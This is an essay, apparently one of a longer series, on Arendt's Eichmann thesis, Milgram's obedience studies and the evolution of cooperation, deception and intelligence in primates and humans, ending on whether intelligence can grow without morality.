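Eichmann told the police that he had lived his whole life by Immanuel Kant's moral precepts. When one of the judges asked what he meant, he gave a roughly correct version of Kant's main principle, the categorical imperative, saying that the principle behind his will must be fit to become a general law. A thief fails this test because he can't want to live under a law that allows others to rob him.

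Eichmann told the court that he had stopped living by Kant's principle when he was put to work on the Final Solution, and had consoled himself that he was no longer master of his own deeds. Arendt thought he had kept a distorted version of it. For Kant, each person uses his own reason to find principles that could hold for everyone. Eichmann acted as if his principles had to match those of the lawgiver, Hitler. Arendt compares this with the Nazi lawyer Hans Frank's rule that Germans should act so that the Führer would approve if he knew what they were doing.

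The two principles lead to opposite conclusions about a deportation. Kant's requires the official to ask whether he could accept a law under which others might deport him and his family, while Eichmann's requires him to ask only what Hitler wants, without considering the people on the train.

The distorted principle also demanded more than obedience, because a man who identifies with the source of the law will go beyond his orders. It allowed no exceptions. Eichmann admitted helping a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple from Vienna, but he was embarrassed about it and said he had confessed these "sins" to his superiors.

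The episode shows that Eichmann had some moral knowledge, since he could state a demanding moral principle. It is less clear whether he sincerely held even his own version of it. In *Thoughtlessness Revisited*, published in the Jewish Review of Books, the intellectual historian Richard Wolin regards the appeal to Kant as one more attempt to provoke and deceive the court.

### The man in Argentina

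Lionel Abel's *Aesthetics of Evil* (1963), an early review in Partisan Review, criticized Arendt for saying nothing about Eichmann's political views, as if a man like him couldn't have any. Historians later found a good deal of evidence about those views.

David Cesarani, who wrote a standard biography of Eichmann, argued that Arendt had seen too little of him. In a passage Wolin quotes in *Arendt, Banality, and Benhabib*, Cesarani says she watched Eichmann testify on four days at most, while he was answering friendly questions about his career, and missed his combative performance under cross-examination. She relied mainly on transcripts, which covered far more than four days of testimony but consisted largely of what Eichmann said while on trial for his life.

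Arendt's critics also say she had made up her mind in advance. Four months before the trial, she wrote to the philosopher Karl Jaspers that she wanted to see this "walking disaster" in "all his bizarre vacuousness". *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past* (Parvikko, 2008) traces the idea back further, to a 1945 essay in which Arendt described Himmler as a respectable family man rather than a fanatic or a pervert. Luban replies that the trial made her give up her long-held theory that Nazi evil was "radical", so she wasn't simply finding what she expected. Both points seem fair, because she expected to find an empty man but hadn't worked out what that would mean.

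The most important new evidence comes from the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth, whose book *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* appeared in English in 2014. She pieced together the scattered "Argentine papers", which include Eichmann's own manuscripts and the transcripts of his conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi who had served in the SS. Eichmann and his friends had claimed that Sassen was a journalist who met Eichmann in a pub and got him drinking. Stangneth told Gal Beckerman in *Taking the Banality Out of Evil* that this was nonsense. By her account, a group of Nazis was meeting to discuss how to bring their ideas back to power, and they consulted Eichmann as their expert on the Jews.

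At the last of these sessions, in 1957, Eichmann gave a long closing speech, which the political theorist Roger Berkowitz quotes in The American Interest. Eichmann said he had indeed been a "cautious bureaucrat", but also a "fanatical warrior" for his people's freedom, and that whatever benefited his people was a sacred law to him. He said he regretted nothing and wouldn't pretend to have been converted just to win approval. He added that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews counted by an SS statistician.

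This speech could have been a performance too. Stangneth says that Eichmann reinvented himself for each new audience, and a braggart among old Nazis had reason to play the warrior. But Sassen's group wanted him to help them portray the murder of six million Jews as a myth, as Wolin explains in *The Banality of Evil* in the Jewish Review of Books. Eichmann kept telling them that it had happened and that he was proud of it, which he would not have done if he had only wanted to please them.

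Eichmann's actions in Hungary in 1944 are better evidence, because they could have ended his career. Germany was losing the war, and Himmler ordered an end to the killing in the hope of better treatment from the Allies. Eichmann defied him, and when bombing cut the railways he organised marches of Jews from Budapest to the Austrian border. Arendt knew about this and thought he was being loyal to Hitler's law over Himmler's orders, while Stangneth thinks he believed in the goal. On either account, he had a motive beyond his own advancement, which Arendt denies elsewhere.

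Eichmann's comments in Argentina also make his use of Kant look less confused. He described his people's benefit as a sacred law, which is close to the principle Arendt says he arrived at by misunderstanding Kant. He may have understood Kant well enough and preferred this principle.

### Can a fanatic be thoughtless?

Arendt's defenders accept most of this. Berkowitz points out that Life magazine had published large parts of the Sassen material in 1960, including some of the worst passages, and that Arendt had read them. She had also read 70 pages of notes that Eichmann wrote to prepare for the interviews. So she already knew that he talked like a fanatic when she called him thoughtless.

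The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argues in *Richard Wolin on Arendt’s “Banality of Evil” Thesis* that fanaticism is one way of not thinking. A believer in an ideology such as Nazism fits all evidence into one scheme, so nothing can count against it. The believer can argue at length and still be unable to understand how things look to anyone who doesn't share the ideology. Benhabib traces this sense of "thinking" to Kant's idea of an enlarged mentality, the ability to think in the place of everybody else. Arendt had written about this idea before the trial.

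In Berkowitz's view, Eichmann came by his beliefs as a joiner. He needed a movement to give his life some importance, found the Nazis, and followed their ideas wherever they led. His commitment was real, but it was more to belonging than to any particular idea.

Arendt illustrated her point with an example in an interview with the journalist Joachim Fest. During the war, a German peasant saw starving Russian prisoners eat pig feed and concluded that they were subhuman. It didn't occur to him that anyone that hungry would do the same. In Berkowitz's translation, Arendt says that Eichmann was very intelligent but had this kind of "dumbness", an unwillingness to imagine what is going on with another person.

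"Unwillingness" is a better word than the "inability" Arendt used in her book. With a small staff, Eichmann forced Jews out of their homes in one city after another, and Stangneth shows that he was a persistent negotiator who used threats when talking failed. To do that, he had to know what people hoped for and feared. He could evidently work out other people's point of view when it helped him get something from them, but he didn't treat what he understood as a reason to stop.

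Wolin has three main answers to these defences of Arendt. The first is that they don't match her own view. In 1964 she told an interviewer that she didn't believe ideology had played much of a role, so Benhabib's claim that Eichmann was banal because he was a fanatic goes beyond what Arendt said. Wolin is right about this. Even Berkowitz thinks Arendt overstated her case when she wrote that Eichmann had no motives.

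His second answer is that thoughtlessness can't explain mass murder, because tens of millions of people are thoughtless and don't commit it. But a common trait can still be part of an explanation. Most people who never consider how strangers feel have no power to deport them. Thoughtlessness can help explain what Eichmann did with his power, but not why a government wanted Jews deported.

Wolin's third answer is that if Eichmann was banal, the Holocaust was banal too. Benhabib points out that this doesn't follow, because a shallow person can do something monstrous.

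Both sides now agree that Eichmann was a skilled organiser and a committed Nazi by the end of the war, that he was more than a cog, and that he lied in Jerusalem. Berkowitz concedes in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Eichmann Tapes are Discovered (Again)* (2022) that Eichmann had become a virulent antisemite, and that Arendt might have emphasised this more if she had seen all the interviews. Altorf, in *Rereading Eichmann in Jerusalem*, reports general agreement that Arendt's book contains historical mistakes. Stangneth, on the other side, still considers the banality of evil an indispensable concept, and the historian Christopher Browning thinks Arendt's concept was important but Eichmann was the wrong example of it.

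Whether Eichmann was thoughtless depends on what the word means:

- If thinking means holding a consistent set of ideas and drawing conclusions from them, he thought a great deal. This is what Stangneth has in mind when she rejects Arendt's description.
- If it means giving weight to how things look to other people, he hardly did it at all, and his conversations in Argentina support Arendt on this.
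- In *The Life of the Mind*, quoted in The Montréal Review's *Adolf Eichmann*, Arendt also used it for the habit of examining whatever happens, and wondered if that habit could keep people from doing evil. This is closest to moral reflection. In 1957 Eichmann did raise the question of whether he had done wrong, but only to announce that he hadn't.

If Benhabib's defence makes every fanatic thoughtless by definition, calling Eichmann thoughtless adds nothing to calling him a fanatic. The claim is informative only if some fanatics do think in her sense, meaning that they understand what their victims are going through, take it seriously and carry on regardless. Some of the men Himmler praised at Posen for enduring the sight of corpses may have been like that.

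### Obedience in the laboratory

The picture of Eichmann as an obedient functionary owes more to the psychologist Stanley Milgram than to Arendt. Milgram began his experiments at Yale in the summer of 1961, during the trial. In the first one he published, 40 men thought they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man played the teacher and read pairs of words to a "learner" in the next room, who secretly worked for Milgram. Each time the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine that seemed to give electric shocks, from 15 volts up to 450. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

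Twenty-six of the 40 men (65 per cent) went all the way to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled or stammered as they did it. Milgram concluded that ordinary people without hostility can become agents of a destructive process, and wrote that Arendt's idea came closer to the truth "than one might dare imagine".

Arendt insisted that Milgram had misunderstood her. She believed that in politics "obedience and support are the same", and that Eichmann had supported the regime willingly. Milgram's experiment also doesn't much resemble Eichmann's career. The men in it were visibly distressed, which suggests they thought they might be doing something wrong. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end, and some secretly gave weaker shocks than he had told them to. But Eichmann carried on in Hungary after his superior had told him to stop.

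The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that even Milgram's participants were simply obeying. They propose "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with the project and its leader and believe the work is worthwhile. Milgram's participants thought they were helping science.

One piece of evidence is how people responded to the fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who was given that order continued. But those people had already resisted three times, so they were the most reluctant participants. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in 2014 by using only one of the phrases with each participant. For ethical reasons, they also replaced the shocks with a milder unpleasant task, picking insulting words for increasingly likeable groups. Participants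 kept going longest when the phrase appealed to the needs of the experiment, and gave up soonest when it was an order.

Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith also described the versions of Milgram's experiment to people and asked how far each would make a participant identify with the experimenter or with the learner. More of Milgram's participants had obeyed in the versions that those people thought would favour the experimenter. In the Yale archives, Haslam and Reicher's team found that many participants had later written that they were glad to have contributed to research. This finding is weaker because Milgram had by then told them what anyone who thought they had just given 450 volts would want to hear, that nobody was hurt and that the study was valuable.

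Engaged followership fits Eichmann much better than blind obedience. It explains why he took the initiative, and it is close to Berkowitz's account of a man who needed a movement. But it leaves open how much a follower understands or believes. Someone can identify with science without having thought about whether a particular experiment justifies hurting a man.

### Ordinary men or willing executioners?

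Historians have had much the same argument about Reserve Police Battalion 101, the policemen from Hamburg in Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, their commander told them to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted immediately, though others dropped out once the shooting began. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

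Browning, who drew on Milgram, stressed deference to authority and conformity, since a man who refused to shoot would look weak and leave the dirty work to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen replied in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they shared Germany's widespread hatred of Jews and thought killing them was right.

Browning and Goldhagen relied on the same interrogations from the 1960s. Goldhagen disregarded what the policemen said in their own defence unless other evidence supported it. They had good reason to lie about their motives, but Browning objected that this method leaves mainly testimony that supports Goldhagen's argument. The commander's offer shows that the policemen weren't forced to shoot, but not whether they went along with the group or believed in what they were doing. With 500 men, both were probably true of many.

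### Skill without reflection, or in the service of belief

In Arendt's account, Eichmann could work out how to move hundreds of thousands of people across Europe, but he did not reflect on what he was doing or consider what it was like to be one of them. In Stangneth's, he used his organising skill out of conviction, because he knew what the trains were for and thought it was good.

These readings differ about what might have stopped him. Heinrich Grüber, a Protestant pastor, asked Eichmann several times to exempt certain groups of Jews, and was later sent to a concentration camp for trying to help others. At the trial, Eichmann's lawyer asked Grüber whether he had ever told Eichmann that his actions were immoral. Grüber hadn't, because he thought words would have been useless. Arendt thought a clergyman perhaps had a duty to find out whether they were, and Eichmann told the court that nobody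 had ever reproached him for doing his job. Grüber was probably right. Eichmann had twelve years after the war to hear what the rest of the world thought of him, and in 1957 he still told Sassen that he had done nothing wrong.

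## Did cooperation and manipulation evolve together?

Eichmann used his understanding of people's hopes and fears to deport them. Most people use the same kind of understanding to comfort a friend or share out a job. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about which use came first. If primates became clever by outwitting one another, we should expect clever manipulators and need to explain why most people are decent. If primates became clever by working together, we need to explain the manipulators instead.

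### Clever animals with easy lives

In 1966, the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that the lemurs she had watched in the wild were much worse than monkeys at handling objects, but had social skills that were about as good. Most scientists then thought that finding food and using tools had made primates intelligent. Jolly suggested that the social skills had come first.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in 1976. Apes in laboratories solve problems much harder than any they seem to face when feeding in the wild. Humphrey proposed that their hardest problems come from dealing with one another, because a rival, unlike a plant, can change its behaviour in response to what an ape does. Animals that outwit their rivals leave more offspring, so each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last. Moll and Tomasello, in *Cooperation and human cognition*, summarise this as a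 theory about social competition, but Humphrey also thought that sympathy tempers the selfishness of social animals. By sympathy he meant a tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own.

Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) described such a social life in a Dutch zoo. An ageing male who had lost the top position helped a younger male take it from their common rival, and regained some of his old privileges. In 1988, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected the research in *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that primate intelligence evolved largely to handle competition and alliance within social groups. It covers making friends and making peace as well as cheating, and is unrelated to the personality trait called Machiavellianism.

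Byrne and Whiten were especially interested in tactical deception, in which an animal gains an advantage by using normal behaviour in a way that others are likely to misread. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* retells a well-known case. A chimpanzee heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him. He had a fear grin on his face, and he worked his lips until it was gone before he turned round.

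He may have known what his rival would conclude from the grin, or he may have learned from earlier fights that turning round with a grin gets him attacked. The second explanation requires a good memory but no idea of another animal's mind. Byrne and Whiten's definition covers both possibilities. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), they reported that baboons and especially chimpanzees accounted for a disproportionate number of known cases, while lemurs and their close relatives accounted for none. The cases that seemed to require an understanding of others' intentions came mainly from great apes.

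### Bigger brains, more tricks?

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used such records to test the hypothesis. According to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, they compared 18 species and corrected for how much researchers had watched each one. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of learning and planning, deceived more often. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the group made a significant difference.

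The group-size result is awkward because keeping track of many companions is supposed to make social life difficult. In *Monkeying around* (University of St Andrews, 2004), Byrne explains that a successful deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, including their relatives and past quarrels, and that this learning depends mainly on the neocortex. But an animal that learns quickly about others can also learn whom to trust and how to make peace. Byrne expected cooperative skill to show the same pattern, if anyone could measure it. Deception was what observers had recorded, and they may have been readier to see it in a chimpanzee than in a lemur.

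Other researchers doubt that social life explains brain size at all. In 2017, Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham compared more than 140 primate species. Diet predicted brain size, but several measures of social life didn't. Fruit-eaters had brains about a quarter larger than leaf-eaters of the same body weight. One possible reason is that fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so a good memory helps in finding it. Another is that fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs, though that wouldn't explain what fruit-eaters use their large brains for.

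In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner calculated how large a brain would evolve if it took energy to grow and run but helped its owner obtain energy. They tried different mixtures of challenges, and a brain and body of human size evolved when 60 per cent of the challenges involved individuals coping with nature on their own, 30 per cent involved cooperating to cope with nature, and 10 per cent involved competing with other groups. Competition between individuals, which is central to the idea that apes became clever by outwitting one another, contributed almost nothing. The percentages depend on assumptions about how skill turns into energy, so they are much less certain than they look.

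Some evidence also supports the social theory. Sterelny (2007), in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, points out that environmental changes affect many species at once, so they can't explain why only our ancestors developed human intelligence. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on social problems but not on other problems. Six species is a very small sample, but the result suggests that social life can sharpen social skills even if diet largely determines brain size.

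### What toddlers do better than apes

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues think competition explains much of ape intelligence but not what is special about humans. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) argues that the crucial difference is shared intentionality, the ability to take part in joint activities with shared goals and intentions. For example, two people carrying a table through a door both know they are doing it together, and each adjusts to the other.

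A chimpanzee can understand what another chimpanzee is trying to do without wanting to do it together. Tomasello and colleagues came to think that this understanding can't be the whole difference between humans and other apes, because evidence showed that apes understand others' intentions better than researchers had thought. Their theory therefore also includes people's motivation to share goals and experiences.

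The best-known evidence comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks were to copy a solution, follow someone's gaze, use a hint to find a reward, and work out what a person had tried and failed to do.

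Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social trials, the children got 74 per cent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no sign of a general intelligence factor.

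The comparison was not quite fair, since the experimenters were human and the children were reading their own species. Most of the social tasks also involved learning from a helpful adult, and none required outwitting anyone. In a separate 2004 experiment, Brian Hare and Tomasello found that chimpanzees made little use of a person pointing to hidden food to help them. The chimpanzees did much better when the person reached for the food as if to take it himself. Apparently they could work out what someone wanted but didn't expect anyone to help them.

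Tomasello's critics think he draws too sharp a line between competitive apes and cooperative humans. According to *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, all monkey and ape societies are based on cooperation, because living in groups protects them from predators. Persson, Sauciuc and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring shared intentionality*, report continuing disagreement about what shared intentionality consists of and how far it extends. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that the advantages of cooperation today can't explain why our ancestors evolved a greater appetite for it and the ancestors of chimpanzees didn't, because natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future benefits.

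### Cooperation that rewards intelligence

Simulations can test whether a proposed explanation would work, though they can't show what happened to our ancestors. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated populations of 50 individuals that played repeated games with one another. Each individual's choices came from a small artificial neural network, a set of connected units that turned both players' payoffs from the last round into a probability of cooperating in the next. Some networks had no internal units and always made the same choice. Others had up to ten units for calculation and ten more for memory.

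The payoffs came from two standard games:

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | One cooperates, the other defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 each | 2 each | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector |
| Snowdrift game | 5 each | 1 each | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects, just as a driver would rather dig the car out alone than stay stuck.

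An individual's fitness was its average payoff minus a penalty for the size of its network. Fitter individuals had more offspring, whose networks changed slightly at random and could gain or lose units. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation for 50,000 generations, ten times for each game.

The rules did not reward size directly, but larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation was spreading. A good memory doesn't help in a population that always defects. Once some individuals cooperate conditionally, a network with memory can cooperate with them and refuse to help the rest. Many successful networks resembled tit for tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move, though they often retaliated only after two or more defections.

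When cooperation became common, individuals that always cooperated could spread because they avoided the fitness penalty of a large network. They were easy to exploit, so defectors and "false cooperators", which cooperate at first and then stop, could spread too. These cycles repeatedly made larger networks useful. In the snowdrift game, selection for large networks also grew stronger as conditional strategies became more common, much as Humphrey had imagined. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative.

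Larger networks didn't make the populations more cooperative on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was somewhat rarer when networks were larger (a correlation of −.23), and in the snowdrift game the correlation was practically zero (.009). Populations with larger networks varied more, and some reached higher levels of cooperation than populations with smaller networks could. The number of units is a crude measure of intelligence, but these results are still a good reason to doubt that greater intelligence by itself makes a group cooperative.

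### Cooperation that rewards deception

McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, studied deception with a simpler model. It has three kinds of individual:

- Conditional cooperators help those who help others, but sometimes make mistakes.
- Honest defectors never help and don't hide it.
- Tactical deceivers never help either, but pay a small cost to hide it.

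Suppose that receiving help adds 1.5 to a player's payoff and giving it subtracts 0.5, as in McNally and Jackson's example, and that hiding a defection subtracts 0.1. Conditional cooperators who meet only each other earn 1 per round. An honest defector among them gets help by mistake a fifth of the time and earns 0.3. A deceiver who fools them 80 per cent of the time gets help in 84 per cent of rounds, because they also help him by mistake in a fifth of the remaining cases. He earns 1.16, more than the cooperators.

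Deceivers therefore spread until nobody is left to fool. Deception then lowers their payoff by 0.1 per round and gains them nothing, so honest defectors replace them and no cooperation remains. If deceivers can fool people only half the time, they earn 0.8 and never spread. Neither case produces a lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers.

McNally and Jackson found that cooperators and deceivers can coexist if people get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. They assumed that when 10 per cent of the population are deceivers, each deceiver fools people 90 per cent of the time, and when half are deceivers, only half the time. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, where a strategy's success depends on how common it is. With the payoffs above, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, with both earning 0.35 per round. If hiding a defection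 lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the share of deceivers falls to about 19 per cent.

Deception benefits the deceiver in this model only because other people cooperate. McNally and Jackson therefore predicted more deception in species that cooperate in more ways, and tested this on 24 primate species. They gave a species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. More cooperative species did have more reported deception, even after they controlled for neocortex size and the number of studies of each species.

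Neocortex size no longer had a significant effect, which seems to contradict Byrne and Corp. But the estimates from 24 species are so imprecise that a sizeable effect could have gone undetected. McNally and Jackson also relied mainly on anecdotes, and call their result initial support rather than an authoritative test. The model supports the claim that cooperation can favour deception more strongly than the data do.

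In a more recent model, mind-reading helps cooperators. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated players who infer from one another's choices how much each values other players' payoffs. A "Bayesian Reciprocator" values another player's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the player is also a reciprocator. It can therefore tell a selfish refusal to help from a refusal to help someone who has behaved badly. When the same players met at least three times, reciprocators became more common than selfish players, and cooperation spread.

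The reciprocators succeed partly because their selfish competitors are so simple. Selfish players in the main simulations take the best payoff available each time. None of them can read minds and pretend to be a reciprocator until stopping would bring a higher payoff. The reciprocators' concern for others comes from the formula that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave them, and they use mind-reading only to work out whom to care about.

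### Teaching children to lie

A 2015 study by Xiao Pan Ding and her colleagues provides more direct evidence that understanding minds makes deception possible. They studied three-year-olds who couldn't yet lie in a simple game. A child hid a treat, and an adult then asked where it was. Children kept the treat if they misled the adult and lost it if they told the truth.

Some of the children then had several training sessions about mental states and learned, for example, that people can have false beliefs. The others learned about physical concepts instead. After the training, the first group began to deceive the adult consistently, and did so significantly more than the second group. The difference was still there more than a month later. Because both groups had training, extra attention from adults can't explain the difference.

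Ganguli's *Anatomy of Lying* describes three parts of a lie. The liar has to realise that he knows something the other person doesn't, predict how she will interpret what he says, and see an advantage in misleading her. Training about minds teaches the first two. The children probably saw the advantage already, since they wanted the treat before the training.

The children hadn't become less moral, since misleading an opponent in a hiding game is hardly wrong and learning to lie is a normal part of growing up. Ding and colleagues were testing deception, so their experiment can't show whether the same training would have made the children better at helping someone.

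### Why exploiters might stay rare

In 1995, the psychologist Linda Mealey used frequency-dependent selection to explain why only a small minority of people are psychopaths. Cheating works best when it is rare, because people are trusting and have had little practice at spotting cheats. As cheats become more common, people grow suspicious, and cheats run into one another more often. Mealey thought that some people are genetically disposed to exploit others, and that evolution has kept their numbers low. She thought that others become exploitative because of their circumstances, so their numbers vary more between societies.

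The hawk-dove game shows how such a balance can arise. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. Hawks fight for it, while doves display but retreat if the other animal attacks. Two doves each get half the prize on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove. Two hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gets V and the loser loses C, so each hawk gets (V − C)/2 on average.

With a prize of 2 and a cost of 50, two hawks that meet lose 24 each on average. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −24p + 2(1 − p) and a dove's is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.04, so the stable share of hawks is 4 per cent. Whenever the cost is greater than the prize, the stable share is V/C, where V is the prize and C is the cost.

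| Share of hawks | A hawk's average payoff | A dove's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 1.74 | 0.99 |
| 4 per cent | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 per cent | −0.60 | 0.90 |

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many people are psychopaths. The 4 per cent depends entirely on the chosen prize and cost (a prize of 10 would give 20 per cent), so its closeness to some published rates of psychopathy is a coincidence. The same balance would result if everyone played hawk 4 per cent of the time, so the game doesn't show that exploiters must be a separate kind of person. The hawk strategy also represents only aggression, and a manipulator may never fight anyone.

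It is uncertain whether Mealey's theory is true of psychopaths. A trait can also stay rare because it is harmful and new mutations produce it as fast as selection removes it. The typical diagnosed psychopath plans badly and often ends up in prison, which looks at least as much like a disorder as a finely adapted strategy. Mealey's supporters can reply that failure in a modern society is weak evidence of failure in small ancestral groups. Data on how many children psychopaths have had in different kinds of society would help, although modern birth rates are a poor guide to those of the distant past.

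### What groups do to bullies

How much exploiters lose also depends on how other people respond. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherer bands stay fairly equal because their members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They mock him, ignore his orders or shun him. If that fails, they may drive him out or kill him. In the hawk-dove game, raising the harm done by fighting from 50 to 100 would halve the share of hawks to 2 per cent.

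Boehm later argued that such punishment, over many generations, favoured people with more self-control and helped produce the human conscience. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from recent foragers, who may not live as their distant ancestors did. Punishment also reaches only people who get caught. A man can avoid it because he doesn't want to bully anyone, because he controls himself, or because he bullies people in secret. Groups that punish bullies may therefore favour better concealment as well as better behaviour, as McNally and Jackson's model of deception would suggest.

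Stopping a dangerous bully requires manipulation too. The people who want to be rid of him need the skills of good conspirators, even though they are protecting the group. They have to work out who else is angry, sound those people out without alerting him, and agree on a plan he won't expect.

### One ability, several motives

Cooperation and manipulation seem to have evolved together in the sense that they use many of the same abilities. As *Trust and Cooperation* points out, predicting what others will do is valuable whether they are partners, enemies or prey. A saleswoman who notices that a customer is embarrassed about the price can quietly show him something cheaper, or use his embarrassment to sell him the expensive one. Both require the same insight, and how she uses it depends on her motives.

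Even if cooperation and manipulation evolved together, a person may be able to manipulate people without caring about them. Psychopathic people, for instance, are slightly worse than others at reading minds, but far more callous than that weakness would explain. Sympathy, fear of punishment and the wish to do things together may have evolved under some of the same pressures as mind-reading, but they are separate motives, and people can have more or less of each. Most people have enough sympathy to treat their friends well and enough self-interest to mislead a stranger now and then. Much everyday manipulation probably comes from these people, so we don't need a special type of exploiter to explain it.

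## Do these cases show that intelligence can grow without morality?

Even if skill and concern for others are separate, people might still become more moral as they become more skilled. The cases so far can't rule this out, because each shows a person at only one level of skill. The cases also differ in what the person lacks.

### What each of them lacks

| | What he does with the moral question | What is missing |
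| --- | --- | --- |
| The psychopath, as researchers usually describe him | Knows the rule and is unmoved | Moral motivation |
| The sincere Machiavellian | Knows the rule and dismisses it as naive | The judgement that the rule applies to him |
| The ideologue, such as Werner Best | Argues at length from false premises | Readiness to change his mind |
| The functionary, such as Arendt's Eichmann | Never asks it | Reflection itself |

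Real people don't always stay in one row. Eichmann is a functionary in Arendt's account and an ideologue in Stangneth's.

"Little moral reflection" describes the functionary well. It may also describe many psychopaths, though nobody has measured how much they reflect on morality. It poorly describes a Machiavellian who has thought about honesty and concluded that honest people get cheated. It also poorly describes Best, who thought a great deal but was unwilling to consider anything that could have counted in the Jews' favour.

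A functionary who has never asked whether his work is right might stop if somebody made him ask. His case is evidence that clever people won't necessarily examine their aims without prompting. Best would probably have responded to the question with another essay justifying his work, and a psychopath could reach the correct answer and ignore it. Both are evidence that examining one's aims is not enough to make someone act rightly.

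### Do skill and conscience come apart in both directions?

Some brain-damaged patients can read but can't recognise faces. This single dissociation might only mean that recognising faces is harder than reading. Other patients can recognise faces but can't read, and a difference in difficulty can't explain both groups. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and consider it much stronger evidence that two abilities depend partly on different mechanisms.

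A double dissociation between planning and moral reflection would require some people who plan well and reflect badly, and others who do the reverse. Psychopathy is not even a clean single dissociation, because people above the PCL-R cut-off tend to plan badly and their moral judgements differ only slightly from other people's.

Conversely, a person can be moral without being good at reading people. Philosophers often illustrate this with Jeanette Kennett's comparison of psychopaths and autistic people in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). Some autistic people find it hard to read others but become what Kennett calls "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents" (quoted in *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility*, 2010). MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Autism and Sociopathy* give two possible explanations for the contrast. Both groups may understand morality equally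 well, but only autistic people are motivated by it, or both may have equally little empathy, but only autistic people can tell moral rules from conventions.

This offers some support for separate mechanisms, but less than it seems. Reading people is only one part of strategic intelligence, and many autistic people plan and reason very well. Kennett's cases also show moral concern, which isn't the same as examining one's own aims. A man who strictly follows the rules he learned as a child may be conscientious without ever having questioned them.

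Even a true double dissociation, in which each capacity can fail without the other, would not mean that planning and moral reflection are independent. Someone with a bad knee may be able to drive but not cycle, while someone who never learned to use a clutch may be able to cycle but not drive. Yet both activities need good eyesight, and better eyesight improves both. Similarly, better general reasoning could improve both planning and moral reflection.

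An experiment that improved people's skill and then measured their morality would be more informative. Ding and colleagues came close to this in a study of three-year-olds, but they measured only deception.

### Cleverer people commit fewer crimes

On average, more intelligent people are less violent, or at least less often convicted of violence. The largest study is Frisell, Pawitan and Långström's *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012). It linked 700,514 Swedish men's scores on conscription intelligence tests to records of violent crime from 1973 to 2009. The tests used a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among men who had a brother in the study, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8 and those without averaged 5.2, a gap equivalent to about 10 IQ points.

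Family background could produce such a gap, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers with each other. Courts had convicted 6.6 per cent of the full brothers. One more point on the scale would reduce that risk to about 4.5 per cent in the ordinary analysis, but only to about 5.4 per cent in the comparison between full brothers. Errors in the intelligence test explain part of this difference but probably not all of it, so some of the link does seem to come from what brothers share.

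The link doesn't seem to be confined to men of low intelligence. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, a 2015 study by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, used nine measures of offending from official records for Finnish men born in 1987. Stewart-Williams puts the number of men at more than 20,000 in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. Offending fell fairly steadily as intelligence rose, with some signs of a curve at the very bottom and top.

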